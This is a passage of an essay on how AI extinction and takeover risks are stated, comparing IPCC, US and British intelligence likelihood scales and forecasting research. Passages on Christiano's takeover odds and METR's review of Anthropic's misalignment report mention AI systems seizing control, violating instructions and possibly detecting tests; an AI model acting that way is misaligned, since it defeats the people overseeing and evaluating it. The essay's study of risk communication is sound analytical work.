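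The preliminary report of the UN's 40-member scientific panel, appointed by the General Assembly, doesn't appear to define likelihood or confidence terms either. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but "may" is compatible with almost any probability. For economic growth, by contrast, the panel quotes a median forecast from a large survey and a separate figure for rapid AI progress.

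The preliminary report lists examples of subjects on which the panel can't yet draw confident conclusions. The list includes effects on jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons, but not loss of control. Because these are only examples, the omission doesn't show that the panel is confident about loss of control. A rating next to each finding would show readers how confident the panel is in it.

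The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and say nobody has to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues argue that this obscures disagreements that the panel's mandate requires it to document. They want the panel to present competing views with the basis for each, and to describe the strength of the evidence in calibrated language. One of these critics, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

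A confidence scale could hide a split among scientists if their competing views aren't reported too, because "medium confidence" might describe 40 moderately confident scientists or two opposed camps of 20. In its guidance, the IPCC addresses this by asking authors to decide early which subjects need a range of views and which need a single collective view.

The panel is free to make such a change. The resolution that created it did not specify how it would decide its working methods, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026). The ratings for evidence and agreement would be the easiest part to adopt because they don't require members to agree on a single probability.

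## How intelligence agencies state likelihood and confidence

American and British intelligence agencies expect their analysts to give a likelihood even when the evidence is thin, as long as they also say how thin it is. In the same situation, the IPCC's rules would often not allow a likelihood. An intelligence analyst may have to tell a president this week whether one country will invade another, using a few photographs and intercepted messages, when the invader's leaders may not have decided. An AI forecaster's position is closer to that analyst's than to that of the IPCC, which can draw on thousands of papers.

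### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet satellite states that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, recalls in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability* that the head of the State Department's planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

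They had worked on the text together without noticing that they disagreed, because they could all accept the phrase. The same could happen with an open letter that called human extinction from AI a serious possibility, since people who put the probability at 3% and people who put it at 70% could all sign it.

Ten years later a similar phrase misled President Kennedy. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts that the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success, but their report said only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote the report thought readers would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable.

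Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to standardize the vocabulary. They began with 11 phrases, then decided that their evidence could never support such fine distinctions and cut the list to five. These were "almost certain" (about 93%), "probable" (75%), "chances about even" (50%), "probably not" (30%) and "almost certainly not" (7%), each with a margin of 5 to 12 percentage points. They reserved "possible", without a modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. The word was meant to prompt readers to make contingency plans, much as the IPCC's "cannot be ruled out" does for extreme sea-level rise.

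Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the chart. Others, whom he called the "poets", argued that it gave language a false precision and that many readers would miss the intended meaning anyway. Kent conceded the point about readers. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement on most other terms. An introductory note to a later copy of Kent's essay concludes that his efforts to quantify these judgements "did not prevail".

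Kent recounts that officials once ordered tables on how a foreign power might divide up its future nuclear material, which the analysts could produce only by guessing. The analysts worried that someone would separate the tables from the written warning, so they printed a notice across them in red against using the figures without the full cautionary text. A p(doom) posted online has no such protection. Evan Hubinger's remark that present models pose a low risk was in a separate post, so it was easy to lose.

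### How the Iraq estimate led to reform

In an October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, US intelligence agencies wrote "We assess that Baghdad has begun renewed production" of mustard gas, sarin and other chemical agents, and "we judge" that all key parts of its biological weapons programme were active. Friedman and colleagues point out that such verbs imply only that a statement is probably true, which could mean 55% or 95%. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles. A Senate committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major judgements were either overstated or not supported by the intelligence reporting.

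Vague wording made weak evidence harder for readers to notice. But it was only part of the failure, since a clearly stated probability of 90% would also have been wrong.

Congress passed an intelligence reform act in December 2004 in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence on Iraq. According to the US intelligence community's page on *IC Analytic Standards*, the act required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to make someone responsible for the objectivity and quality of analysis. ODNI set standards in Intelligence Community Directive 203 in 2007 and approved revisions in January 2015 and June 2023. In Britain, the Butler Review examined the intelligence on Iraq. Powerbase's *Professional Head of Intelligence Analysis* says the review led to a new post in 2005, whose holder now sets standards for more than 1,700 analysts.

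### What Directive 203 requires

ODNI's current *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended) gives analysts seven probability bands, each with two permitted terms. The British scale also has seven bands.

| US terms | US range | British term | British range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
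| Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely; probable | 55–80% | Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The bands are the best-known part of the directive, but several of its other rules would have prevented more of the errors in the reporting of AI risk:

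- Analysts should identify their sources and describe anything that affects their quality, including age, possible bias and how much access the source had.
- They should separate information from assumptions, and explain what happens to the judgement if an important assumption turns out to be wrong.
- They should assess plausible alternatives, particularly where an improbable event could have a very large effect.
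- They should state the likelihood, timing and nature of an outcome clearly enough for someone to check the judgement later.
- They should say whether the judgement has changed since their last report, and what new information or reasoning changed it.

The directive also says analysts should not avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong, and must not shape their judgements to advocate a policy. Hubinger's post on X, which endorsed a resignation in protest, would presumably fail the second requirement, although such posts are not held to it.

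An analyst who states a confidence level, such as "high confidence", must not put it in the same sentence as a likelihood. Under that rule, Maria Lind's 10% could become:

*It is very unlikely that AI will cause the deaths of at least a tenth of humanity by the end of 2050, assuming that no major government restricts its development before then. We have low confidence in this judgement, because there are no past cases and a month of further study could move the estimate to 2% or to 30%.*

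American intelligence analysts must not state a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because a reader could easily take "low confidence" as a comment on how probable the event is. The IPCC allows the combination, so its "likely" range for sea-level rise, given with "medium confidence", would break the American rule.

The agencies themselves don't always separate likelihood from confidence. Their 2017 report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election included a list of probability terms, but Friedman and colleagues note that the agencies used none of them in the report's key judgements. The CIA and the FBI had "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin had tried to help Donald Trump win, while the National Security Agency had "moderate confidence". The agencies didn't state whether the National Security Agency thought the claim less likely to be true. Most readers would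 probably conclude that it did, and they may be right.

### The British yardstick and its gaps

British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which dates from the early 2000s. The UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) describes the current version, which has gaps between its probability ranges. "Highly unlikely" ends at about 20% and "unlikely" begins at about 25%, so no term covers a probability of 22%.

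The guidance doesn't explain the gaps, but they matter less than they seem to, because the boundaries are approximate and an analyst who thinks in steps of five percentage points will find a term for every step except 50%. People do seem to think in such steps. Friedman and colleagues found that about three quarters of forecasts were multiples of five, even though forecasters could choose any whole percentage. The gaps also discourage analysts from arguing over whether 20% should count as "unlikely". Because no term covers 50%, an analyst has to judge whether an event is more or less likely than not.

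"Realistic possibility" is the term most likely to mislead an outsider, because in a British intelligence assessment it means a probability of at least about 40%. An MP who calls human extinction from AI a realistic possibility may mean only that it is worth worrying about.

British analysts also give each key judgement a confidence rating of high, moderate or low. They base it on how good the information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. They add a short statement of where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what could reduce it. The rating helps show how easily the judgement could change, which p(doom) figures almost never show.

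### The case for words

The British guidance states likelihood in words because a figure such as 55% would suggest more precision than most intelligence can support. The US National Intelligence Council gave a similar reason in 2007. Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". Analysts also worry that numbers will make them overconfident, or make readers forget that the figures are opinions.

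Researchers can test some of these claims because they are about how people behave. Friedman and colleagues used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in a tournament funded by a US intelligence agency. The 380 questions were about world politics, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date. If analysts can't tell 62% from 68%, rounding both to the middle of a band should not reduce accuracy, and might even improve it by making rash forecasts less extreme.

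Friedman and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. Someone who gives an event 60% scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if it happens and 0.6² = 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The table shows how much worse the average score became after rounding.

| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
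|---|---|---|
| The directive's seven bands | 0.7% worse | 6.1% worse |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% worse | 40.4% worse |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 11.8% worse | 236% worse |
| Two bands, like "we assess" | 31.4% worse | 562% worse |

The superforecasters' percentage losses are large partly because their original scores were so good, and because a few questions raise the averages. Their median loss was 142% when forecasts were rounded to two bands and 1.7% when they were rounded to the directive's bands. The directive's scale does better than seven equal bands because its bands are narrow at both ends, where rounding hurts superforecasters' scores most.

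The best forecasters can make finer distinctions than the official words allow, but most people lose very little accuracy by using the directive's scale. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief considers the seven bands prone to misunderstanding and proposes four, which might be easier to remember but would probably lose more information.

The average forecast in the tournament was made only 76 days before its question closed. Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions about forecasts several years ahead, and a forecast of extinction by 2050 is even further from anything they tested.

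The worry about overconfidence has some support. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. When participants estimated probabilities, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially the less accurate ones. But when they made decisions based on someone else's numbers, they were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information, the opposite of the effect critics feared numbers would have on readers.

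### Words, numbers or both

The losses from the directive's scale are small only if readers know the bands, and few do. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested ways of supplying the bands by showing 924 people statements that used the directive's terms. Some people saw the range in brackets after each term, some could click to open a table, some could hover over the term to see its range, and the rest got no help. With the range in brackets, people's interpretations matched the directive 66% of the time on average, compared with 32% for people who got no help. The table and the hover text helped little, if at all, presumably because people didn't bother to use them. The IPCC's terms had produced much the same result.

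Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, compared words, numbers and the two together in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers, with or without words, conveyed the intended probability better than words alone and made readers better at telling low probabilities from high ones. Adding the word to the number brought no further benefit, so the word may be unnecessary when the number is given.

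Dhami and Mandel (*Words or numbers?*, 2021) therefore recommend that intelligence agencies reconsider their reliance on words. They accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that some readers are bad at interpreting them, but they think training can reduce both problems, whereas words are inherently vague. Their recommendation seems right for readers who want to know the probability. It doesn't answer the complaint that a number makes a guess look like a measurement, because an experiment on whether people understand "10%" as 10% can't show whether the 10% was worth stating.

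### "Low confidence" in the headlines

The directive applies to the agencies, not to the newspapers that report on them. In February 2023 The Wall Street Journal revealed that the US Energy Department had changed its view on the origin of Covid-19. Its headline was "Lab Leak Most Likely Origin of Covid-19 Pandemic, Energy Department Now Says". The department had made this judgement with "low confidence", which the article explained but the headline left out.

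Low confidence usually means that the information is scant, doubtful or fragmentary, not that the conclusion is improbable. At the time, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought, also with low confidence, that the virus had probably spread naturally from animals to people. Anyone who took the phrase to mean "probably false" would have had to reject both explanations. People who saw only the headline might have thought that the question was nearly settled.

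This happened again in January 2025, when the CIA said it had "low confidence" that a research-related origin of Covid was more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. The New York Times headline, "C.I.A. Now Favors Lab Leak Theory to Explain Covid's Origins", left out the low confidence. The Associated Press included it in its headline, so lack of space is a poor excuse. The CIA contributed to the problem by putting a confidence level and a comparison of likelihoods in one sentence, which seems to go against at least the purpose of the directive's rule.

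Officials can also ignore the standard when they speak in public. In an opinion article, O'Neill (2025) accuses Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, of presenting a congressional report's findings as definitive, although the report left out alternative explanations and misused confidence levels. O'Neill's criticism concerns a partisan dispute, but the directive covers analysts' written products and gives the public no right to hear the caveats.

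### 10% on three scales

The table gives the approved terms an official would use for the 10% in "a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade", and for some other figures. The IPCC's bands overlap, so its column shows the narrowest term that applies.

| Probability | US directive | British yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
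| 1% | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 5% | Almost no chance, or very unlikely | Remote chance | Extremely unlikely |
| 10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 50% | Roughly even chance | No term | About as likely as not |

All three systems express 10% as some form of "unlikely". On Kent's chart it would be "almost certainly not", which covers 2% to 12%. These translations follow the rules, but they would make a worried researcher sound reassuring. A minister who reads that human extinction within ten years is "highly unlikely" will probably give it little further attention.

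These words describe only how probable an event is, but the case for acting also depends on how bad it would be. The chance that a particular house will burn down this year is far below 1%, yet people still buy insurance. Kent noted in a footnote that if something important has a 30% chance of being true, calling it "improbable" will convey "a much more negative attitude than you intend". He thought a few more words would solve the problem.

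The US directive requires analysts to consider improbable events with large effects and to explain what their judgements imply for the reader. An official who followed its rules could write "very unlikely (about 10%)" and then explain that the event would be the worst in human history. Anyone quoting the official would probably leave out the explanation, as reporters did with "low confidence".

Hubinger's estimate of ">10%" doesn't fit any single likelihood band, because it covers part of "very unlikely" and every band above it. An official who translated it as "very unlikely" would be adding a 20% ceiling that Hubinger never gave.

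The scales are even less useful for very small probabilities. On the British scale, both medians from the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey, 5% and 1 in 15 million, are a "remote chance", despite the huge difference between them. A 1% chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance means 8,000. A government might reasonably spend far more to prevent the first than the second.

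Intelligence agencies had little reason to distinguish 1% from one in a million, because for most of their questions both figures mean that the event won't happen. The two forecasts also get nearly the same Brier score if the event doesn't happen, 0.0001 for 1% and almost exactly zero for one in a million. The tournament results therefore can't show whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart, and a writer who needs to distinguish them has to use numbers.

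### Paul Christiano's "high risk"

On 9 November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a lecture series in Toronto with what he called his most important sentence. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes it as "I think there is a high risk of an AI takeover", followed by a time horizon of three years. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and neither ordinary people nor the US president could stop them.

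Much of this statement is good by the directive's standards. It describes the event more clearly than almost any other public statement on the subject, gives an explicit time horizon, and shows with "I think" whose judgement it is. But "high risk" is on none of the three scales. Doctors may call a 5% chance of dying in an operation high, though a gambler wouldn't call a 5% chance of anything high. "Risk" also mixes probability with harm, so listeners can't tell whether Christiano thought a takeover was probable or just far more probable than is acceptable for something so bad.

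Christiano gave numbers a week later in a podcast interview. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports that he put the chance of a takeover near 50% over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, and at 10% within one year. In intelligence agencies' terms, his "high risk" meant something like a "roughly even chance", with a condition that wasn't in his opening sentence, and the one-year figure is "very unlikely".

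Both terms are correct, but each on its own would give a reader a very different impression. If the risk stayed at 10% a year, the three-year figure would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. For that figure to reach 50%, the risk in the second and third years would have to average about 25% a year, assuming that both estimates have the same condition. Christiano apparently expects the danger to grow quickly, which the phrase "very unlikely" doesn't convey.

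The interview also contained a third number. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano as seeing a 1 in 3 chance that, without any slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. This number concerns what AI will be able to do, while the 10% is the chance that it will actually take over. If AI would need that much power to take over, the two figures suggest that he sees about a 30% chance of a takeover once such AI exists.

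Press headlines differed in how much of Christiano's estimate they kept. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) keeps the event and the number, although "next year" could mean the calendar year 2027. It also gives Christiano's position at OpenAI, but he was speaking as a private citizen. The headline of *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) refers to "a three-year alarm bell", which keeps the time horizon but gives no likelihood.

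The subtitle of Wells's article says that AI "will probably kill most of us". In the opening that Wells quotes, Christiano said it was "reasonably likely many people would die" during a takeover or soon after. The subtitle changes "many" to "most" and omits both the takeover and the three years. In an American intelligence report, "probably" would mean at least 55%. If Christiano put a takeover at 50% and thought that four in five takeovers would kill most people, the probability of a takeover that kills most people would be 40%, which would be "unlikely" in such a report.

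The directive would also require comparing the new judgement with the old one. In 2023 Christiano put the total probability of an AI takeover at 22%, without giving a date. His new estimate of near 50% in three years is much more alarming, even though it is conditional. Someone briefing a legislator should include both figures and look for his reasons for the change.

### METR's "low" risk

The evaluation group METR came closer to the intelligence standard in October 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, or the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage.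 But METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This keeps likelihood and confidence separate, as the directive requires. An assessor can judge a risk to be low even when the evidence is poor, just as the CIA could favour one explanation of Covid-19 with low confidence. The review also discloses that METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and that Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing.

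A careless writer could still turn METR's assessment into two opposite headlines, one saying that independent experts agree AI risk is low and the other that they found the safety evidence inadequate. Both would be accurate but incomplete. A better sentence would be "METR thinks the risk from Anthropic's July 2026 models was probably low, but says the company's evidence was too weak to be sure." The date is necessary because a low risk from the July 2026 models is consistent with a high risk from their successors, and Hubinger and Christiano were both talking about future systems.

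What counts as a "low" risk depends on the harm. A 1% annual risk might be low for a flood, but it would be extremely high for the death of a billion people. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. Without numbers, a legislator can't tell whether the risk doubled or increased a hundredfold.

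The headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) show why numbers would help even an expert reader. According to one, its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Four separate arguments support this claim, but each has a weaker conclusion, two that such misalignment is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely", a term on none of the three scales. Several weak arguments can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same reason. More than one might fail at once if, for example, the models can tell when they are being tested, a possibility Anthropic lists among the report's limitations. With a number for each step, METR could check whether the conclusion follows.

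METR has drawn the same distinction in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that there was a "very low" risk of catastrophe from AI automating research. In November, with much wider access to private data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Legislators can ask more definite questions about that threshold than about the word "low".

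In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims that an outsider could verify or refute, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. The directive's rules could help with the first problem straight away, because a company can define "low" without a better way to measure the risk.

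## Whether to give a number at all

A company that defines "low" as below 1% still has to show that its own risk is below 1%. Some critics think nobody can show this for an AI catastrophe, and that governments should ignore attempts to do so. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes this case most fully. The two computer scientists object only to using extinction forecasts in public policy, not to making them as an academic exercise or to companies using them for their own decisions.

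"AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy" argues that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways: by pointing to past cases, by deducing it from a theory, or by asking the sceptic to trust the forecaster's judgement. It argues that all three fail for AI.

### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of an accident from the records of a *reference class* of similar drivers. Choosing the class takes judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the answer by only 20%. The choice is harder for political events. Philip Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015, because no country had ever left, yet it also belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial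 revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps to predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

An exchange under the online essay *AI might kill everyone* shows how much the choice of reference class can matter. One reader put the risk of human extinction over the next ten years at about 1 in 10 million, and noted that a typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies 1 in 100,000 per decade. The essay puts the chance of doom at a few percent and says a philosopher's 30% isn't crazy. Those figures aren't for the same event or period, but much of the gap must come from disagreement over whether to treat humans facing AI as a typical mammal species. Someone who looked only at species that had to compete with a more intelligent one would get a much higher figure.

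A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests then help them estimate how big an impact would darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture. The closest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates of how much computing power AGI would need, which assume it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, it has no bearing on whether people would stay in control. Researchers have more evidence now than in 2024 about some of the steps that could lead to extinction, including cases of AI systems violating their instructions, but they have no accepted theory for deriving a probability of extinction from those cases.

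Plenty of data may not be enough either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extrapolation covers another seven, so a slight change in the pattern over that range could make the answer a thousand times smaller.

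The remaining basis for an estimate is judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the reasons that participants in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave for their estimates, and found ordinary speculation. For example, AI might accidentally wipe out humanity by cooling the planet to make computers run faster, or it might seek resources in space and leave people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but they don't think it makes a forecaster's hunch better than anyone else's. The resulting estimates differed by orders of magnitude, even among people who had spent months arguing with each other.

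titotal adds some reasons for the spread. The format experiment described earlier, in which people gave much lower odds of extinction when they had to answer as "1 in X", also had a question about AI alone. The median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a 600,000-fold difference. Multiplying many steps together can also go badly wrong. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of the Republican nomination, on the assumption that he had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages (0.5⁶ is about 1.6%). But a candidate who gets through one stage is more likely to get through the next, and Trump won. Maria Lind's three-step estimate could have the same fault.

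An average is usually better than a typical individual guess if people's errors are independent, because some of the errors cancel out. Shendruk therefore goes a little too far in saying that averaging only turns many baseless numbers into one. Narayanan and Kapoor make the better objection that forecasters may all share the same bias. They also worry about the tournament's method, which rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts because nobody could wait until 2100 for the answer. Its published medians now give future participants an obvious figure to aim at, so later estimates could converge even if nobody has learned anything.

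### A forecaster who never goes below 1%

People often trust a forecaster who can't explain a judgement but has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that no record could justify this trust for rare events.

Two forecasters, F and G, each predict a different set of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G gives 1% to a one-in-a-million event. F is the better forecaster. How many forecasts would we need to tell this from their scores with 95% confidence?

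The penalty for a wrong forecast depends on the scoring rule. The Brier score uses the squared error. The logarithmic score uses the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, and a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty.

G's minimum probability is ε, which here is 0.01. Only a fraction ε of the events have a true probability below ε, and on those events F's average advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score. Averaged over all events, the advantage is about ε² (one ten-thousandth) under the logarithmic score and ε³ (one millionth) under the Brier score. The scores vary far more than that by chance, with a variance of about 0.1, so an average over N forecasts has a standard error of about √(0.1/N). For this error to be much smaller than F's advantage,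 N has to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ (a hundred million forecasts) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (a trillion) for the Brier score.

The arithmetic is sound, but the set-up makes G's error unusually hard to detect. If F and G predicted the same events, luck would affect them almost equally, and their scores would differ only on events with probabilities below 1%. About 100,000 shared forecasts would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question was about an event that rare. A simpler test is to count how many of the events G puts at 1% happen. If G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events and none happens, G is probably guessing too high, because a well-calibrated forecaster would have only a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, chance of that result.

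Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call the overestimation of very unlikely risks "simply empirically undetectable", but they are right about AI extinction. Showing from outcomes that a forecaster who never goes below 0.01% is overestimating would take about 30,000 questions, and a record on floods and coups wouldn't show whether the same person overestimates the danger from superintelligence.

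They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up, because forecasters who are unsure do best to report the mean of the range they consider possible. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. The mean is 3.4%, though the median, 0.1%, may be closer to what most people would call that person's belief. This isn't really a bias, because by the ordinary rules of probability, someone with those beliefs should give the event a 3.4% chance. But readers need to know that nearly all of the 3.4% comes from the one-in-three chance that the person gives to the risk being 10%.

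### The demand for a justification

Narayanan and Kapoor's last premise is that a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Anyone can ignore a tip for the Kentucky Derby, but a government that restricts what people may do has to justify the restriction to them. Their example is a limit on releasing AI models openly. The government would be asking the many people and companies that benefit from open models to give them up because of a number that nobody can explain.

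This premise would hold even if the others were wrong. If a forecaster had a superb record but gave no explanation, a minister would still have nothing to say to the people burdened by the policy. But a minister with a convincing explanation may not need a number, and the Gladstone report mostly did without one.

But a rule against imposing controversial beliefs on others doesn't by itself favour the developer over the bystander. If building advanced AI puts everyone at risk, bystanders never agreed to that risk, and they could reasonably reject the belief that it is safe.

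### What numbers show

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts, wrote a reply in a personal capacity. The employee grants that the details of p(doom) matter less to policymakers than knowing which warning signs to look for, but argues that numbers help people find out where they disagree. For example, one person might put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another at 10%. Both might say they would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. The first, who gives such an attack a 1% chance, would raise their estimate of catastrophe to one in a thousand. The second, who gives it an 80% chance, would raise theirs only to 10.2%.

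The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of an attack, followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe, already gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the overall risk that person started with. This mistake helps the employee's case more than it hurts it, because nobody could have spotted it if the first person had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "unlikely".

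Numbers also let people check a forecaster later. In December 2021, Metaculus opened a question on whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. Its forecasters' combined estimate was 34% within days and 45% by 28 January. Joe Biden was then calling an invasion a "distinct possibility", and on 9 February Al Jazeera published an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". Two days later the estimate rose to 70%, and Russia invaded on 24 February. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this example, because wars have past cases and the answer arrived in weeks. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as its effects on jobs, where a forecaster can build a relevant record.

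The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, Tetlock's project with AI forecasters, is based on the hope that accuracy on smaller questions is some guide to accuracy on extinction. Harford explains that it covers losses from AI ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe, to a tenth of humanity. The evidence so far is discouraging, since experts and superforecasters disagreed about extinction but did about equally well on the tournament's short-range questions.

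People who refuse to give numbers usually imply them anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would help "even if the risk is negligible", and they expect limits on AI development to increase the risk. A reader can't tell whether "negligible" means 0.1% or one in a billion, and Sherman Kent's experience suggests that two readers who agreed on the word could have very different figures in mind.

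None of this helps much if listeners misunderstand what the number is. In *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, the programmer Valentine (2026) points out that most probabilities people meet, such as rain forecasts and the odds of surviving surgery, come from a known procedure, so they assume the same of an AI researcher's 20%. A client whose financial adviser gave a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that it was a guess, even an honest one. People also disagree about what a given number means. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, baffled experts by calling herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%.

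Valentine finds no good solution. A researcher can explain that there are no good models and then give a number, but people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation. Saying "a small but serious chance" leaves out the estimate. Citing a survey median is accurate but doesn't give the researcher's own answer. Refusing to give a figure and saying only that the risk is far too high conveys very little. Even Gold, who wants public warnings without numbers, accepts that probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs.

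### Who has to prove what

A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay thought that someone who can't say how large the risk is also can't confidently say that restricting AI is unnecessary or would make matters worse. The reader agreed with choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, but asked whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof isn't equal, because people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify their estimates, including against the suspicion that they are too high. Their reasons for suspicion include that people who choose to work on AI tend to believe it is powerful, and that giving a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment in AI safety circles. They also mention reasons why estimates might be too low, but set those aside.

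In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) also thinks the burden of proof is unequal, but puts it on those who would dismiss the risk. The worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price would treat warnings about AI like chest pains in an emergency room, where doctors treat many people for heart attacks they aren't having because missing a real one is so dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor would treat AI developers rather like defendants in a criminal court, which lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent.

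Both arguments seem right, but about different decisions. Price is writing about whether to take a risk seriously, in response to a 2023 editorial in which the journal *Nature* told people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Listening, investigating and monitoring take fairly little effort, so weak evidence can justify them. Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about rules that stop people from doing things, which need stronger evidence. Price's argument doesn't show that a warning strong enough to justify an investigation is also strong enough to justify a ban.

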